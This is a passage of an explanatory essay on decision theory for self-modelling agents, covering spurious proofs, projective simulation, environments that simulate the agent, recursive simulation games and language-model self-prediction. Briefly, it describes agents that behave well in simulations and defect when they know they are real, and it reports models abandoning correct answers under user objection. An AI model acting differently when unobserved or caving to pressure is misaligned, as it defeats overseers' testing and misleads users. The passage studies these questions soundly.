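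Self-AIXI handles all three rows the same way, by choosing the best action now and using its self-model to predict its later actions. But philosophers have long debated whether a rational agent should always adapt to its later preferences. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, whose work is mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote about whether reason requires a worse course of action just because a later self will find something else attractive. An agent that could stick to its plan at the depot would get 8.5, while one that adapts gets 0. The self-model should predict whether the agent can stick to its plan.

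An agent that plans several steps ahead can still ignore some of what its plan implies. Wyeth and Hutter point this out for their variant of AIXI that predicts actions and observations together. Its forecast of the next observation uses the actions up to that point, but not the actions it intends to take later. The courier described earlier, for example, does not know whether it is a bold robot in a flat district or a cautious one in a hilly district. An intention to drive on with a low battery would be evidence for the flat district, but a forecast of the next road that uses only the actions so far would leave this evidence out.

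### When the choice is already known

In all these calculations, the robot set its first action and predicted only the later ones. If its self-model also covers the present choice, the robot may know what it will do before comparing the options.

Suppose the courier is certain that it will decline. The probability of a delivery if it accepts is, by the usual rule for conditional probability,

P(delivery | accept) = P(delivery and accept) / P(accept) = 0/0

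which is undefined, so the robot can't compare accepting with declining.

This kind of certainty is hard to rule out in the standard theory, because a Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, such an agent should know its own action if it knows its source code. Agents with limited reasoning power may not always work out their action in advance, but sometimes they will.

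An agent can also reason with logic instead of probabilities. It then gets an answer about what an action it won't take would lead to, but the answer can be absurd, because in ordinary logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the robot will decline, then "if the robot accepts, it earns 10" and "if the robot accepts, it earns nothing" are both true.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, this leads to a wrong decision. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In *Embedded Agency*'s version, the agent and its universe are short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe program pays out whatever the agent takes.

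The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of this form:

"If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

The reason is Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The argument applies the theorem with P as the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

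1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof if it searches for long enough.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0. Since x is greater than y, the agent takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P is also true, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it can reason about its own code.
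6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step is logically correct, and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating P as a prediction of what it would get by taking the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thought doesn't help. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never sees what it would have received.

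P is also a fixed point, but it leads the agent to the worse choice, so a self-simulating agent has to check more than whether its predictions about itself come true.

### Remedies and their costs

If an agent allows for hardware failure, it is never certain of its own actions, so the probabilities are well defined. They can still be misleading. Suppose the courier robot accepts only when a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and always crashes when damaged. Its expected payoff given that it accepts is then very low, so it declines when healthy. That payoff is correct for a damaged robot, but it doesn't show what a healthy one would earn by accepting. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still follow the usual bad argument for the case where it does.

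#### Forced exploration

Random exploration, which also helps Self-AIXI, can show the agent what an unusual action leads to. In epsilon-exploration, the agent tries each action with a small probability, epsilon. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the resulting evidence as data on what happened when simpler versions of the agent explored. The equivalent for agents that use proofs is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. The five-and-ten argument then fails at step 2, because the agent can't prove that finding P would lead it to take the 5.

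Exploration can involve only a small loss. If the courier robot accepts one in 100 of the offers it would otherwise decline, and loses 2 on average each time, the average loss is 0.02 per such offer. The loss is much higher if a single mistake can put the robot in a canal. The data from exploration may also be out of date, because an earlier version of the robot might have behaved differently after accepting.

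The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Even unpredictable exploration can give the agent a wrong estimate of a policy, because taking an action once at random can have different results from taking it regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might pay off, because the interviewer can't foresee it or regards it as a one-off, but a policy of stealing would lose the agent the job.

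#### Treating the present action as free

The agent can also leave its present action out of the self-model, as the courier does. It sets the action by intervention and predicts only what follows. In the five-and-ten problem, it replaces its own output in the universe program with "10", and the program returns 10. It then tries "5", and the program returns 5. The agent compares these results without using the spurious proof, so it takes the 10.

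*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* justifies a similar step by proposing that agents ignore the difference between choosing reliably and committing themselves in advance. A reply to the post agrees that this works for the five-and-ten problem but identifies it as an ordinary causal intervention, so it may fail on other problems that the proof-based approach was meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver. In that problem, a driver passes two identical exits and can't tell which one he has reached. He makes the same decision at both, so it is unclear whether treating it as free at one exit should also change what he does at the other. Agents that predict the chooser raise similar difficulties.

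An agent that leaves out the present action also needs reliable predictions for situations it normally avoids. A courier that has always declined has never seen what it does after accepting, so it can only guess unless it can read its charging rule.

#### Limits on proof search

The agent takes the 5 only after a long enough search, so one could make it stop searching earlier. But a time limit also excludes useful proofs, and harder problems need longer ones.

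The agent could instead look for any proof that gives the results of both actions, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action. This works in the simple universe, where the shortest proofs show that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they hardly get longer when the universe becomes more complicated. So if the designer replaces the universe program with a more complicated one that does the same thing, the shortest proof can be spurious.

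Proof length might still help separate real consequences from spurious ones. For example, an agent could trust the claim "if I do this, that will follow" only when the claim's proof is much shorter than any proof that the agent won't do this. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this kind of rule fails. The case uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Action 1 yields 10 if these axioms are consistent and 0 if they are not. Action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove from the axioms that doing so would yield 10.

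Nearly all mathematicians believe that the axioms are consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. Yet the axioms prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The proof is short:

1. If the agent takes action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10.
2. The axioms can confirm that the agent found this proof and took action 1, so they also prove that it gets 10.
3. It gets 10 only if the axioms are consistent, so the axioms prove their own consistency.
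4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only inconsistent axioms can do that. The axioms are therefore inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

If the axioms are consistent, no proof from them, of any length, shows that the agent will avoid action 1. The false forecast therefore passes the proof-length test. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although the better choice was available.

Demski and Garrabrant study these cases because they reveal a gap in the theory of choice, not because they expect intelligent machines to have trouble choosing between banknotes. People make such choices without a theory. Someone who is sure to take the ten may think "I'd have to be blind to take the five", which is an odd forecast, but still takes the ten. For the courier, setting the present action by intervention is enough, as long as nothing else in its world depends on a prediction of that action.

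### A random walk through memory

In projective simulation, an agent chooses an action by a random walk through its memory, without proofs or explicit calculations of expected value. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) describes this memory as a network of "clips", which are short pieces of remembered or imagined experience made up of perceptions, actions or both. A new perception activates a clip, which activates another with some probability, and so on until the walk reaches a clip that triggers a real action.

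In the simplest version, each perception s has a direct link to each action a, with a weight h(s, a) that starts at 1. The probability of going from s to a is

p(a | s) = h(s, a) / (sum of the weights from s to all actions)

After each round, the agent updates every weight:

new h(s, a) = h(s, a) − f · (h(s, a) − 1) + reward

It adds the reward only to the link it has just used. The forgetting rate f, between 0 and 1, pulls all weights back towards 1.

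Briegel and De las Cuevas illustrate this with a robot that guards a row of doors. An attacker disappears at one door and reappears at the next one to the left or right. Before moving, the attacker shows an arrow, but the robot does not know what it means. At first, the robot moves left or right with equal probability. If it has earned a reward of 1 three times for going left after a left arrow, and f is 0, the weights for left and right are 4 and 1. The next time it sees a left arrow, it goes left with probability 0.8.

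The success rate, averaged over 1,000 simulated robots, approached 1 without forgetting and levelled off at a lower value with forgetting. When the attackers reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, the robots with forgetting adapted sooner.

The agent can also "reflect" before it acts. Each link has a tag that records whether it led to a reward the last time the agent used it. If the walk reaches an action whose tag is bad or missing, the agent starts again from the perception. It does this up to a maximum of R attempts and must take whatever action it reaches on the last one. If only the right action has a good tag, the probability of choosing it is

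1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

where p is the probability of reaching it in one attempt. For p = 0.5, two attempts raise the probability of success to 0.75, and three raise it to 0.875. In the simulations, robots with two attempts learned faster than robots with one. The extra attempts take time, however, which matters if the attacker moves quickly.

#### How much of a self-model it contains

The simplest network hardly contains a self-model. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) describes it as one layer of perceptions fully connected to one layer of actions, and classifies the method as a form of tabular reinforcement learning. The network gives the right probability for the agent's next action, but only because it produces that action. It does not predict the next perception, so the agent can't use it to predict its own later actions. The tags add a little, since they predict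 whether an action will bring a reward.

Longer walks come closer to self-simulation. A courier robot's walk might go from "battery at 19" to "turn back" to "at the charger", which replays the robot's actions and their results. Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, describes such walks as simulations of plausible future experience, because sequences frequent in the past will also be frequent in the simulation. The agent can vary and combine clips to create episodes that never happened, and these can guide its real actions. Briegel calls the agent "always *ahead* of itself" in this sense. He does not claim that the model explains consciousness or human freedom.

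A replay of this kind is a joint model of the agent and its environment if the walk follows each link as often as the corresponding step happens in reality. The update rule above does not ensure this, because it strengthens links that bring rewards, whether or not the corresponding steps are common. Suppose a separate charging rule can override the network. Over ten trips, the courier drives on three times, earning a reward of 1 each time, and the charging rule makes it turn back seven times, with no reward. With no forgetting, the weights are 4 for driving on and 1 for turning back. The walk therefore predicts driving on with probability 0.8, although the actual frequency was 0.3. A courier that used 0.8 as p would accept the offer and lose money.

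Briegel and De las Cuevas allow other update rules, and a rule that counted how often each step occurred would remove this bias. But the weights would then reflect frequency instead of favouring good actions, so the agent would need a separate way to compare the results.

The method makes the agent's choices easy to trace. *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes* (2026) interprets the walks as "deliberation paths" and studies learning through changes in the links. An engineer could use such a path to see which memories led the courier to accept. Explaining a past decision this way is easier than predicting what the robot will do ten minutes later. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) lists tests of projective simulation on standard learning problems, robots, models of animal behaviour and quantum computations. Good results on these tests would not show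 that the walks predict the agent's later behaviour, because an agent can learn to earn rewards from direct links alone.

### Goals as predicted events

In all the examples so far, the designer specified what the agent should value. A 2026 proposal is to look for an agent's goals in its self-model instead. In this informal account, the agent's goals are the events that are likely according to its self-model, but only if the agent acts to make them happen.

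The proposal gives no formula, but one could identify a goal by comparing two probabilities. Suppose the courier predicts a 0.98 probability of ending the day with a charged battery, but only 0.1 if it stopped going back to the charger. A charged battery is then one of its goals, even if nobody wrote "keep the battery charged" into its payoffs. This method could suit an embedded agent, which has no separate channel for receiving rewards from someone outside the world.

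The definition gives strange results for the delivery. After accepting the offer, the courier predicts failure with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 if it kept driving. Failure is therefore likely, mostly because of the courier's own actions, so it seems to count as a goal. A successful delivery doesn't count, because its probability is 0.2. The definition also excludes any goal that an agent pursues with little chance of success.

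A further test could separate goals from side effects. If someone moved the charger, a courier whose goal was a charged battery would drive to the new place. If a second robot finished the delivery, so that turning back no longer made it fail, the courier would still turn back. Its behaviour adapts to keep the battery charged, but not to make deliveries fail. This test requires a self-model that can predict how the robot would act in changed circumstances, not just how it usually acts.

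The definition also makes it harder to say that an agent has chosen badly. The agent that takes the five-dollar bill predicts that it will get 5, and that outcome depends on its action. Getting 5 would then be its goal, so taking the bill would be a success. To call the choice a mistake, one needs a standard that does not come from the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, such as its preference for more money over less.

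## When the environment contains a simulation of the agent

An agent's environment may also run a model of the agent. Suppose a dispatcher has a copy of a courier robot's software. Before each shift, the dispatcher runs the copy on a simulated trip with a battery reading of 15, and gives the courier well-paid jobs only if the copy keeps driving. The courier may start every shift with a full battery and never see a reading below 20, but the jobs it gets still depend on what it would do at 15.

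An environment model that predicts offers from the history and the next action is not enough, because two robots with identical histories can receive different offers if they would behave differently at 15. The courier can learn from experience that its offers are poor. To work out that a lower charging threshold would improve them, it also has to know what it would do at 15, a situation that its history doesn't contain.

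### Environments that run the agent's policy

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition of such environments. An ordinary environment computes the next observation and reward from the history h and the latest action a. An extended environment is a function

μ(π, h, a)

that also takes the agent's policy π as an input. It can run π on any history, real or invented, before it returns the next observation and reward. An ordinary agent can act in an extended environment without any changes to its design.

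Testing a separate copy leaves the real robot's memory untouched. Rewinding an ordinary environment would not have the same effect. If the dispatcher drained the real robot's battery to 15, watched it and then recharged it, the robot would remember the test and might act differently afterwards.

The invented history can even be one that the agent would never produce. Suppose two agents always choose action *a* in practice. An extended environment simulates each agent on a history in which the agent has just chosen *b*, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent would then choose *a* and 0 otherwise. If one agent would return to *a* and the other would repeat *b*, only the first gets the reward. Every ordinary environment would reward them equally, because their real behaviour is identical.

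In an environment called Tempting Button, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and -1 for not pushing it. In a room without one, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history with a button added, and the real agent gets -1 if the copy pushes the button and 1 if it doesn't.

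| What the agent does when it sees a button | Room with a button (25%) | Room without a button (75%) | Average per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes it | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Leaves it | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |

An agent that pushes with probability q earns 0.5 − q on average, so tossing a coin earns 0. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps with each of five random seeds. All four did worse than a coin toss, averaging −0.45 for Q-learning, −0.47 for DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), −0.50 for A2C and −0.24 for PPO. Pushing a button brings an immediate reward, and in a room without a button all actions do equally well, so these algorithms cannot attribute the losses to their tendency to push.

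A program that never pushes anything earns the maximum average of 0.5 without a self-model, so success in one extended environment is little evidence of self-reflection. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose to measure self-reflection by a weighted sum of an agent's total rewards across all computable extended environments whose total rewards stay between −1 and 1. Each environment has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The researchers argue informally that a high score requires an agent to consider its own hypothetical behaviour. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and it depends on the programming language used to measure K.

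### An agent that checks its own history

Another of their environments rewards the agent for ignoring its past rewards. It takes the real history, changes every past reward to 0 and runs a copy of the agent on the result. The real agent receives a reward of 1 if its action matches the copy's and -1 otherwise. This is hard for a learning agent, because its actions normally depend on its past rewards.

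Alexander and colleagues tried a modification they call a reality check. Before acting, the modified agent checks that it would have taken each action recorded in its history. If every action matches, it acts as the original agent would. If one does not, it ignores the rest of the history and repeats its first action from then on.

For a deterministic agent, the check never fails on the real history, so the real agent's response to any such history stays the same. But a copy that receives the altered history will eventually find an action that it would not have taken with all rewards at 0. From then on, the copy keeps repeating its first action. The environment then rewards the real agent for repeating its first action, which a standard algorithm can easily learn to do.

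To test this, they combined the environment with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent also had to avoid penalties for failing to match its copy. They ran DQN and PPO, each with and without the reality check, for 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment ten times. The reality check clearly improved both algorithms. It also improved both in a second combination, where the copy had half the real agent's learning rate.

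The reality check makes the copy's behaviour simpler, which makes the environment easier to learn, so these gains do not show that the agents became better at predicting themselves. The check would not help in Tempting Button, where every recorded action passes it because the copy's history differs from the real one only in the latest observation. In an environment that penalised frozen copies, the check would cause a loss instead of a gain, though Alexander and colleagues consider such environments contrived.

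### Two players who watch the same simulation

When two agents try to predict each other by simulation, neither may ever finish, because each simulated agent has to simulate the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two players who choose independently both defect and get 1 each.

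In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), both players see the result of a simulation of their game before they act. If there is only one simulation, players who have seen its result know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect.

The simulated players therefore get the same device. Each time a player uses it, the device runs a further simulation with probability p and otherwise runs none, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

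1. When the device refuses, the players at the deepest level choose their actions without seeing anything.
2. The players one level up see these actions and then choose their own.
3. Each later pair sees all the rounds below it, up to the real players, who act last.
4. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs.

Number the rounds from the deepest level upwards. The real round is number k if the device runs exactly k − 1 simulations, which has probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). Let uₖ be a player's expected payoff from the actions in round k. The players in that round cannot tell whether they are real, so uₖ does not depend on how many rounds follow. The player's expected payoff is then

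(1 − p) · (u₁ + p·u₂ + p²·u₃ + …)

This is also the standard formula, scaled by 1 − p, for an infinitely repeated game in which every round counts and each is worth p times as much as the one before. Since the formulas agree for every pair of strategies, the two games have the same equilibria.

Cooperation in repeated games can rest on a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Suppose both players follow it and have seen only cooperation. Continuing to cooperate is worth 2. A player who defects is real with probability 1 − p and gets 3. With probability p the player is simulated, so the players above see the defection, and the real pair defects and gets 1. Defecting is therefore worth

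3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p

With p = 0.99, this is 1.02, so cooperating is much better. With p = 0.3, it is 2.4, and grim trigger no longer sustains cooperation. The two options are equal at p = 0.5.

The calculation is the same from a player's own point of view. However many rounds the player has watched, the probability that there are n more levels above is pⁿ(1 − p). Kovarik and colleagues show that most rival methods for assigning probabilities to one's own location give this figure. When players act, they know how many simulations lie below them, and only one pair in the chain has that number below it.

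Cooperation is only one of many equilibria; another is for both players to defect at every level. Grim trigger can also enforce an unfair agreement in which one player must cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10. With p = 0.99, the favoured player gets about 2.10 on average and the other about 1.79, both more than the 1 each would get after a breach. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because people would probably agree to use it only if they all expected to gain.

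A fixed limit on the number of simulations removes the cooperative equilibrium. Suppose the device runs each further simulation with probability p = 0.8 but never runs more than three. The first, second, third and fourth rounds are then the real one with probabilities 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Players who see three simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Players who see two know that anyone above them will defect anyway, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies at every level down to the deepest. An uncertain limit can preserve cooperation, but a high p requires many simulations, an average of 99 when p = 0.99.

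The players must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from reality. If they could, they would cooperate in simulations, where they would lose nothing by it, and defect in the real game. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where this condition is easy to meet. Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs an amount up to $100,000. Cecile runs the nested simulations and pays out the amounts from the top level. If her computer is secure, the programs receive the same kind of input at every level and cannot distinguish the real run from the simulated ones. If the programs instead made the payments through online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks. A courier robot that observes traffic, weather and people would be even harder to deceive.

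### One's own action as evidence

In a joint simulation, a player cooperates because other players may see what it does. Meulemans and colleagues study the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and neither can see what the other does. Because their agents use a single mixture over universes, an agent's own action can change its beliefs about other agents.

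Suppose a courier robot plays against another robot from the same factory. The factory installs the same type of controller in both, either one that cooperates with probability 0.9 or one that cooperates with probability 0.1. The courier doesn't know which type they have and gives each a weight of 0.5. Given the type, the two robots choose independently.

If the courier cooperates, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the cooperative type to 0.9. The probability that the other robot cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the courier defects, that probability falls to 0.18.

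| How the courier treats its own action | Chance that the other cooperates, if the courier cooperates | Same chance, if the courier defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence about the controller | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Not as evidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |

With these payoffs, cooperating is better than defecting if it raises the probability that the other robot cooperates by more than 0.5. The increase is 1 for an exact copy with a deterministic program and 0 for two unrelated robots.

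Similarity alone does not guarantee cooperation. If the courier is already 90 per cent sure that both robots have the cooperative controller, its own action gives it less information about the other robot. The chance that the other robot cooperates is then 0.89 if the courier cooperates and 0.50 if it defects. Defecting is worth 2.00 and cooperating only 1.78, so the courier defects, although it predicted that it would probably cooperate. Exact copies that always act alike do not have this problem, because however sure a robot is that both will cooperate, its own defection would still mean that the copy defects. The robot only has to give defection some positive probability, so that its forecast of what happens if it defects is defined.

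Meulemans and colleagues measure how closely an agent's beliefs connect its own policy π with its environment ν, which includes the other agents. For a universe λ made up of π and ν, the degree of functional similarity is

S = log [ w(λ) / ( w(π) · w(ν) ) ]

where w is the agent's initial weight. In the factory example, each controller type determines both robots, so all three weights are 0.5 and S is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If S is 0 for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment.

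Connected beliefs can also improve predictions. In the factory example, the total expected prediction error is at most 1 bit with connected beliefs and at most 2 bits with separate ones. These are only upper limits, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that connected beliefs predict at least as well as separate ones when results are averaged over the universes using their initial weights.

Agents can be similar because they share an origin, as with organisms that share genes or AI systems built on the same base model, or because separate designers arrived at the same solution to a problem. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so an agent that favours short descriptions gives more weight to the universe with copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the standard weighting by description length always connects an agent's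 policy with its environment to some degree, but the connection may fall far short of the 0.5 difference needed here.

### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium takes the other agents' actual policies as fixed when one agent considers changing its own. Kalai and Lehrer, who introduced the grain-of-truth condition, defined a subjective version in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the events that actually occur. The beliefs may be wrong about events that never occur.

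Meulemans and colleagues keep both requirements but allow an agent to treat its action as evidence about what the others are doing at the same moment. They call the result a subjective embedded equilibrium. In their embedded equilibrium, the agents also account for the true similarities between them and agree on how to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently.

Their main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which all agents see every action and know their own payoffs. If each agent plans optimally and its mixture has a grain of truth, the agents eventually play a subjective embedded equilibrium, to within any chosen margin of error in their beliefs. They approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. When agents see only part of what happens, their actions can become correlated through their private histories, and the theorem gives a weaker, correlated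 form of the subjective equilibrium.

The theorem does not guarantee cooperation. Two agents that consider each other unrelated can both defect forever without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs. Agents can also cooperate because they mistakenly believe they are similar. An agent that always cooperates never finds out whether the other would have defected along with it, so this belief can last indefinitely.

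### Cooperation in trained agents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents based partly on this theory to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has a neural network that predicts actions, observations and rewards together. To value an action, the agent runs this joint model forward, so it simulates its own later moves as well as its opponent's. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

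p(a | h) · exp( β · Q(h, a) )

where p is the network's prediction of the agent's own action, Q is the simulated value and β sets how strongly the value counts. After each batch of games, the network trains on the results and learns to predict the improved choices.

The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents that followed randomly chosen rules. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple opponents, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect.

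Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual extortion, not to similarity. An agent that faces varied opponents learns to adapt during a game. An opponent can then extort it by steering it towards cooperation while taking a larger share of the payoff. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents to extort in this way and then paired two of them. Each agent's pressure on the other made both more cooperative.

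The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the theory of embedded equilibria. Agents trained with A2C, which has no model of its own future actions, also learned to cooperate in the mixed pool. A test of the theory would have to vary how similar the agents are, or how strongly they believe they are, while keeping the opportunities for extortion the same.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist judges an action only by what it causes, and objects that cooperating gives the courier good news about its controller but has no effect on the other robot. With either controller type, the two robots choose independently, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the other robot does. Formally, the causal theorist has the agent update its beliefs about its universe on its observations but not on its own actions, which gives the lower row of the table.

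Meulemans and colleagues reply that this treats the agent's choice as independent of the other's when it is not. Two exact copies in the same situation will make the same choice, so they get either 2 each or 1 each. Copies that take this into account get 2, while copies that reason causally get 1. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal reasoning makes an agent's choices inconsistent over time. They add a practical reason, which is that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and cannot easily represent interventions. That may be a reason to expect such systems to treat their actions as evidence, but it does not show that they should.

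The dispute depends on whether a player could really get 3 by defecting while the other cooperates. Exact copies with deterministic programs cannot get this result, so the reply is strong for them. The two factory robots choose differently 18 per cent of the time, so the causal theorist can fairly say that a cooperating courier gave up a possible gain. The reply is weaker still for the courier that treats driving on with a low battery as evidence of a flat district, because the steepness of the road does not depend on anyone's reasoning.

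The two sides have less to disagree about when the environment runs a copy of the agent. If the courier lowers its charging threshold before the dispatcher's test, the change causes better offers. Kovarik and colleagues stress that their result does not depend on a disputed theory of choice, since a simulated player's action affects what the real players see.

Disagreement remains over Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. Alexander and colleagues point out that when the problem is written as an extended environment, the best policy is clearly to take only the closed box. A causal theorist can accept that an agent benefits from having this policy when the predictor simulates it, and still hold that once the contents of the boxes are fixed, an agent that knows it is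 not in the simulation gets $1,000 more by taking both.

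## Using a self-model for self-assessment

An agent can also use its self-model to assess itself. The courier robot might predict whether it will complete a delivery, check whether its model of its own habits is accurate, or estimate whether it would do better with a lower charging threshold. Doing one of these well does not guarantee doing the others well. A robot can predict its failure rate correctly but be wrong about why it fails, and a robot with an accurate model of its habits may be unable to predict how it would behave with different software.

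### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability f happen a fraction f of the time. If the courier is calibrated, nine in ten of the jobs it gives a 0.9 chance of success should succeed.

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is f and the true rate is p, the expected score is

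p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right comes from chance and is the same for every forecast. The second penalizes forecasts that differ from the true rate, so stating the true rate gives the best expected score.

With only its environment model, the courier forecasts a 0.9 chance of success but succeeds at a rate of 0.2. Its expected score, where lower is better, is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. A calibrated forecast of 0.2 would score 0.16, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25.

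A few jobs are enough to reveal such a large gap. If the courier's estimate of 0.9 were correct, the chance of two or fewer successes in ten jobs would be about 1 in 2.7 million. Smaller errors take more jobs to detect. If the true rate were 0.85, the courier would need about 144 jobs before the gap was twice the standard error.

The robot has to accept jobs to collect this evidence, so it discovers overconfidence more easily than underconfidence. If it wrongly forecasts a 0.9 chance of success, it accepts the offers and observes its failures, but if it wrongly forecasts 0.2, it declines them and has no record of how they would have gone.

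A poor self-model can also produce calibrated forecasts. In the example of the two battery readings, the courier always succeeds from a reading of 25 and always fails from 15. If the readings are equally common, always forecasting 0.5 is calibrated but scores 0.25, while a forecaster that used the battery reading would score 0. Grouping the record by battery reading would reveal the difference.

### Finding the faulty model

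A wrong forecast can come from the self-model, the environment model, or both. To find the source, the courier can test each model separately on the record of what happened. At every step, it computes how likely its actual action was under the self-model, and how likely the next observation was under the environment model, given that action. Both models receive the real history, so an error in one does not affect the other's test.

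A convenient measure here is surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gave to what happened. Since the probabilities of the actions and observations in a history multiply, their surprises add up:

total surprise = Σ −log₂ s(a | h) + Σ −log₂ m(o | h, a)

The first sum belongs to the self-model and the second to the environment model. Suppose the courier fails on two trips. On the first trip, it turns back at a reading of 19, although its self-model predicted that it would drive on. On the second, the battery loses two points in a minute instead of one.

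| Event | Self-model's probability for the action | Surprise | Environment model's probability for the reading | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns back at 19 | 0.02 | 5.6 bits | 0.95 | 0.1 bits |
| Battery loses two points | 0.98 | 0.03 bits | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |

The first trip suggests a fault in the self-model, and the second suggests one in the environment model. But one surprising event may be bad luck, and even under a perfect model of a fair coin, each toss has a surprise of 1 bit. The courier should therefore compare each model's average surprise with the average expected under that model. An excess that persists over many trips indicates a fault.

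This test can miss a fault in the abstraction. If the self-model merges the readings 15 and 25 and gives turning back a probability of 0.5, its surprise is 1 bit every time, which matches the expected value. To find the fault, the courier again has to group the record by battery reading.

The result also depends on where the designer draws the boundary between agent and environment. If the designer treated the charging rule as part of the environment, the same unexpected turn would be an error in the environment model.

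### Do language models know themselves?

Anyone with the courier's log could make these checks. An agent has privileged access to itself if it can also use information that an outside observer with the same record lacks. Researchers have looked for privileged access in large language models, with conflicting results.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common test from Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information missing from the records. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that models predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself. The researchers who raised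 this objection found no advantage beyond what they expected from similarity.

#### General knowledge of AI systems

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know their own tendencies. They measured 12 models on nine sets of tests. In one set, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for each academic subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates, and compared these predictions with ones that were not specific to that model. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

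| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
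| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Removing the model from the question did not make the predictions less accurate. The figure of 0.35 may be partly due to averaging, which cancels out individual errors. But when Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour, the predictions matched the model's own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (correlations of 0.27 and 0.25).

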